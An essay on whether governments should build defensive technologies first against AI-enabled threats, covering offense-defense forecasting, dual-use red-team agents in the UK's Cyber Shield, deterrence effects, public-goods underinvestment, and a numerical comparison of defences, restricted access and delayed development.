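Choosing which technologies to build first requires forecasting the offense-defense balance, and such forecasts have a poor record, as the expectation of a short war in 1914 showed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, offer an explanation based on the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between qualitative and quantitative change. Qualitative change introduces a new form of force, such as the dreadnought, a battleship that made older ones obsolete. Quantitative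 change adds more of an existing form, as when Britain and Germany raced to build dreadnoughts.

A new form of force usually calls for new tactics, some of which armies can only discover by trial and error in war. Adding more of an existing weapon changes tactics less, so a model such as the one for invasions is more likely to predict the result.

Garfinkel and Dafoe limited their forecasts to quantitative change. They suggested that larger drone swarms and better tools for finding software flaws could help attackers at first and defenders later. Larger numbers of drones seem to have helped attackers so far, since hits on Ukraine rose as Russia launched more of them. The evidence for software is weaker, because AI has found flaws for defenders but nobody knows how many of them attackers had also found. The later benefit to defenders remains a prediction in both cases. Russia's jet-powered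 drones show how a qualitative change can upset a forecast about numbers, and Garfinkel and Dafoe concede that AI's greatest effect might come from a change nobody has foreseen.

Supporters of building defences first have two good replies to the objection that forecasting is difficult. Sandbrink and colleagues think that their principle can still be useful after a harmful technology has begun to spread, when its effects are easier to see. Some defences are also worth having even if the forecast is wrong. A government wastes money if it buys masks for a pandemic that never comes, but it may help attackers if it funds a tool for breaking into networks that it expected to help defenders. The difficulty of forecasting is therefore a reason to prefer defences that attackers can't use.

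### When a defensive tool helps attackers

The red agents in the Cyber Shield can't meet that standard. An agent that can break into a power company's network for its owner could also break into another company's network for a criminal. The NCSC can restrict who gets its agents, but someone might steal them, and publishing the research behind them would help others build their own.

Defenders may still have the advantage, because they can run a red agent with the owner's permission and then repair what it finds, but they lose it if nobody makes the repairs. This suggests spending more on work that is of little use to attackers, such as testing patches, keeping backups and rewriting old code. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), the NCSC's annual review says that finding and manually patching every flaw can't keep pace with AI, and that even automated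 repair can't fix insecure foundations. The NCSC wants technology that rules out whole classes of flaw. Such technology would help defenders even if every attacker had it too, but replacing old systems takes years.

### Will a state attack more freely from behind its defences?

A purely defensive technology can make war more likely if it protects a state from retaliation. Suppose two rivals have 100 nuclear warheads each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop ten. The shield is nearly useless against a surprise attack by all 100. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 90 of the rival's warheads, the shield can stop the remaining ten. The shield therefore helps its owner most when the owner starts the war, which gives the rival a reason to fear it.

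Biological defences could have a similar effect. A state may hold back from using a contagious pathogen because the disease would spread to its own people. It would have less to fear if it had a vaccine for them, or if its neighbours were so good at stopping epidemics that the disease was unlikely to come back.

Some defences can make states less inclined to attack. Suppose a country must spend $2 on attack to overcome every $1 its rival spends on defence, but $5 on defence to withstand every $1 its rival spends on attack. If the rival divides its budget evenly, attack is the cheaper way for this country to compete, even though it costs twice as much as the rival's defence. If new technology cuts the $5 to $1, the country has much less reason to build an invading army. A defensive technology's effect on the inclination to attack depends on whether it protects a state from being attacked or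 from the consequences of attacking.

The objection has much less force when the defences are meant for small groups. A hospital's backups don't protect a criminal gang, and someone who wants everyone dead doesn't fear retaliation anyway. Patches and air filters also don't protect any state's missiles. Governments that build defences against small groups should mainly worry about the few defences that would also weaken another state's deterrent.

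### Who pays for defences?

Private companies tend to spend too little on defence because much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a security tool would cost £10 million to develop and would save each of 1,000 companies £50,000. The companies would save £50 million in total, but no single company would spend £10 million to save £50,000. Each would rather wait for another to pay. Economists call such a tool a public good because everyone can benefit from it, including those who haven't paid.

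Companies also underinvest in protecting themselves. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. The government has mostly tried to persuade companies to do better. Under its voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, described in the UK Government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), companies agree to make security a board responsibility and to require basic certification from their suppliers. Signatories are named on a public list. There is also £2.4 million to give small businesses 75% off a first certification.

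This objection is a reason to build defences through public programmes such as the Cyber Shield instead of leaving the job to the market. But public funding doesn't ensure that organisations install the defences. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from defensive AI, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. A programme that helps strong organisations first could therefore lead criminals to attack weaker ones instead.

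### Technology or institutions?

Some critics think that advocates of defensive technology put too much faith in invention and neglect the political institutions that make alliances, investigate threats and stop attackers. They point out that strengthening a country against one opponent can leave it no safer overall if the attack moves elsewhere or a frightened neighbour arms itself in response. In their view, history suggests that peace between states has depended more on diplomacy than on which weapons were available.

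The British evidence partly supports them. The NCSC dealt with 337 incidents in the year covered by its review, and most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses. Even states often got in through flaws that already had a patch. None of the uses of AI that the NCSC saw in real attacks created a new class of attack. These victims needed someone to install defences that already existed, and better technology alone wouldn't have changed that.

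But the institutions that critics favour also have limits. The police can't easily find someone who studies software at home with an open-weight model, and diplomacy doesn't work on a group with no state. If investigators stop 90% of attempts and defences stop 90% of the rest, 1% succeed. Raising either figure to 95% halves that, so a government should pay for whichever improvement is cheaper. Britain's 2026 Budget funds both investigation and defences. Besides the Cyber Shield, it provides £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

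### Defences, restricted access and delay

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* treats resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, as a complement to safeguards on AI. They make no policy recommendations, but they consider resilience important because safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents. Their examples include strengthening critical infrastructure, developing tools to detect AI-generated content, and building institutions that can respond to new threats. The limits of safeguards are a good reason to have some second line of defence, but weak evidence for any particular one. Most of these measures come from experience with ordinary disasters and cyberattacks, and few have faced a serious attack that depended on AI.

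Building defences, restricting access and slowing development make different assumptions about the balance:

| Approach | What has to be true | When it disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Build defences first | A good defence exists, and the majority can put it in place in time | Attack stays cheaper whatever the majority builds |
| Restrict access | Attackers need something scarce that others control | The capability becomes easy to copy |
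| Slow development | The leading developers all comply, and defenders use the time | One developer carries on, or nobody prepares |

Suppose a dangerous capability reaches attackers five months after its first appearance, and they then make one attack a month. Without new defences, every attack succeeds. A defence that stops 90% of them takes 12 months to build. The number of successful attacks in the first five years is then:

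| | No delay | Capability spreads seven months later |
|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 55 | 48 |
| Defence ready after 12 months | 11.8 | 4.8 |

The delay prevents seven attacks in either row. That is only about an eighth of the total without the defence, but more than half of the attacks that would still succeed with it. Restrictions that kept half the would-be attackers from getting the capability would halve every number in the table. If each success were a pandemic, 4.8 successes would still be far too many, and the majority would have to rely mainly on restricting access or on a much longer delay. If each were a ransomware attack, the defence alone might be enough.

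The three approaches can also conflict. Staged access gives a new model to some defenders early but keeps it from the rest, and a pause in AI development would delay defensive AI too. If the defence in the example needed the delayed model, it would be ready after 19 months instead of 12, again leaving attackers seven months without opposition. About 11 attacks would succeed, almost as many as with no delay. Slowing down helps most when defenders can build what they need with existing AI, as they can with backups, air filters and most patches.
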